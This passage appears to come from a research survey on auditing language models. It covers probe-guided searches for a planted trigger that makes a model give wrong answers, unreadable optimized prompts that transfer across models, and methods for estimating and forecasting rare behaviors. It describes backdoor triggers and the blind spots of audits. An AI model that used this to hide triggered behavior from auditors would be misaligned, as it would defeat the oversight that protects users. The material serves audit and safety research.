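Graham and colleagues then gave the search a better target by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize the auditing trigger from examples. They used EPO to find prompts that pushed the activations along the probe's direction. These prompts were much closer to real triggers and brought out the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

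A probe direction probably helps because its score can rise gradually. A word such as "log" or "evaluation" can move the activations part of the way and raise the score, even if the model's answer has not changed. But the probe requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have. The experiment shows that EPO can find a complex trigger given a suitable internal target, but it does not show how to get that target without knowing the trigger.

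### Unreadable prompts with ordinary effects

Several experiments suggest that models don't treat gibberish as wholly separate from ordinary text, which weakens one reason an auditor might have for dismissing what it elicits. *Prompts have evil twins* showed that an unreadable prompt can elicit nearly the same responses as an ordinary instruction, and that a fluency penalty usually makes the match worse. One such prompt, matched to "Name two ways to aerate soil", is `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno`.

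The effect also appeared in models that were not used in the search. Melamed and colleagues took 100 prompts optimized on Vicuna-7B, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original instruction. Vicuna's responses got the top rating for 71 of the prompts, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

The search for these prompts started from GPT-4's readable guess at the instruction, so many still contain important words, such as "aerate soil". Those words probably explain some of the transfer, but they do not seem to explain all of it, because the strange tokens also matter. Replacing a single token with a marker for unknown text generally changed the responses more for the optimized prompts than for the natural ones.

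Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether models extract meaning from garbled text. They used a GCG-style search to turn a passage into an unreadable string from which two models could reconstruct the original. They then asked plain-English questions about the passage. Some passages described things that do not exist, so a model could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems.

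The table shows average accuracy for five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Form of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized unreadable text | 80% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled version, so the gain over that row is what the optimization added. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. The drop on arithmetic suggests that the inference is imperfect, since those problems depend on how several quantities relate.

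They also trained three models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the natural instructions, with win rates of 47% to 52% in direct comparisons. This is weaker evidence that the models understood the instructions, because normal answers alone can teach a model a lot. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 58% after training with unreadable instructions, 57% with random tokens in their place and 60% with no instructions.

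A model can process two prompts differently even when it responds to them similarly. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on models' activations could tell optimized prompts from their natural counterparts with high accuracy, using only a few features. Switching off the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt did not consistently harm the optimized prompts more than the natural ones, so these features identify a prompt as unusual but do not explain why it works.

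*Intriguing properties of language models*, George Washington University's summary of this research, reports that in chat models the two kinds of prompt have similar representations in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers and similar ones again near the output. An auditor who compares only outputs would miss the difference in the middle layers.

The optimized prompts also relied on tokens that are rare in the training data, and relied on a few of their tokens much more than the rest. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with a period. Removing the period changed the model's continuations about six times as much as removing "Bee", the next most important token. Continuations of the natural sentence also depended most on its final period, so this reliance is partly due to how models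 process any prompt.

These experiments start from a natural prompt and find an unreadable one with the same effect. An auditor who has found gibberish that elicits a worrying behavior needs to do the reverse and find a readable prompt that also elicits it. Such a prompt may exist, in which case ordinary users could run into the behavior. The results don't guarantee that it does, and failing to find one with a fluency penalty is weak evidence that there is none, since the penalty also makes the search harder.

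### How often a behavior would arise

Bayes' rule shows what a search for fluent prompts leaves out. If $p(t)$ is the probability that someone sends prompt $t$, and $p(y \mid t)$ the probability that the model then shows behavior $y$, the overall rate of the behavior is

$$p(y) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,p(y \mid t)$$

A fluency score estimates $p(t)$, the probability that a user writes a particular prompt $t$, if the scoring model resembles real users. The overall rate of a behavior $y$, $p(y)$, depends on every prompt that leads to it. Investigator agents and other methods based on Bayes' rule do not need to compute $p(y)$, because it is the same for all prompts.

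Nando Tezoh and colleagues built a sampler that illustrates this. For 371 answers from a question-answering dataset, its questions made the answers only slightly less probable than the real questions did. They had trained their model on questions from the same dataset, so its prior was closer to the relevant kind of input than a general model's would be. Even so, the samples show what a question leading to "Roger Federer" looks like, but not what share of all questions lead to that answer.

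Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate the rate itself. Random sampling fails for rare behaviors, since 65,000 random prompts will almost never include an event that happens once in a hundred million. Importance sampling draws prompts from another distribution $q$ that favors the behavior, then corrects for the bias:

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}\left[\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\,p(y \mid t)\right]$$

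If 40% of the prompts drawn from $q$ lead to the behavior, and the ratio $p(t)/q(t)$ averages $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for those prompts, the estimated rate is $10^{-7}$, or one in ten million.

The correction requires a search that samples prompts with known relative probabilities, which GCG does not do because it always keeps the best candidate. Wu and Hilton turned GCG into a random walk that sometimes accepts worse prompts. In the long run, the walk visits each prompt with a probability proportional to $p(t)\,e^{f(t)/T}$, where $f$ is the logit of the target output and $T$ is a constant. If a language model supplies $p(t)$, the logarithm of this expression is $f(t)/T - n\,\mathrm{CE}(t)$, so the walk balances strength and fluency in the same way as a penalized search.

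They tested their methods on models with one, two or four layers. The behavior they measured was the model giving a particular token as its top prediction. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently of the others. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about four billion prompts. The methods then had to estimate rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion with only 65,536 runs of the model.

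Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, but it works only if the search finds some prompts that produce the behavior, a weakness it shares with the search for planted triggers. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly trace back to an input. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely.

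They therefore also tried methods that don't search for a prompt. One method collects activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found that the search-based methods often found no working prompt for the rarest tokens, which made their estimates exactly zero. The earlier evaluation had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. This replaced the zeros but would not be possible in a real audit. A zero is the most dangerous error for an auditor because it makes a failed search look like proof of safety.

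The method that recombines activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that works in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, generates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one activation in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated rate is $10^{-9}$. This method was more accurate when errors in both directions were penalized equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates.

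All these estimates concern a single output token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study whole completions but hold the prompt fixed. For instance, they estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their estimates account for randomness in the model's response but not for variation in prompts.

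*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to deployment. Erik Jones, who also led the work on ARCA, and colleagues mostly at Anthropic measure how likely each query in a sample is to produce the behavior, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. The prediction relies on a regularity in extreme values. If $p$ is the riskiest query's probability of producing the behavior, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

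Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behavior with probability 0.001, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.01. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.05, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.13. A test with 1,000 queries might never show the behavior, but it could still be anticipated from the trend.

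In tests on Claude models from 2024, forecasts of misuse for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Another model had written the queries. The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover users who adapt their prompts to the model or put it to new uses.

Jones and colleagues contrast this with optimization, which can find behaviors too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by getting stuck or searching the wrong kind of input. A forecast from sampled queries can instead miss a behavior because no sampled query comes close to its trigger, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. They suggest weighing both kinds of evidence when deciding whether to deploy a model.
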